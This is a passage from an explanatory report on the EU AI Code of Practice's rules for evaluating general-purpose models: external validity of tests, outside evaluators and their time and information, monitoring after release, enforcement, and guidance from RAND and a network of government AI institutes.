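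The requirement to match the model's expected use is more concrete, with equivalent tools as an example. Developers have to consider the products they plan to build with the model and those that already use similar models. A test of a shop agent might provide the right tools but still fall short on external validity because its customers are implausible.

The appendix also requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find any. The evaluators must have adequate time, and under the code 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is enough to run many existing tests, but probably not to build a simulated company and check it against a real one. Evaluators should also receive information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. The list doesn't include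 records of real use, which they would need to check how closely a simulation matches it.

Developers can run lighter checks that don't meet these requirements while a model is in development, as long as they carry out a full assessment before release. They must also keep monitoring the model afterwards, so the code doesn't rely on simulation alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

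More detailed guidance is still tentative. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may improve external validity, drawing on fields such as psychology, economics and biology. It includes general suggestions as well as specific advice for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people. A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, deals mostly with capability tests. It doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so it gives no instructions for simulating a shop or the internet.
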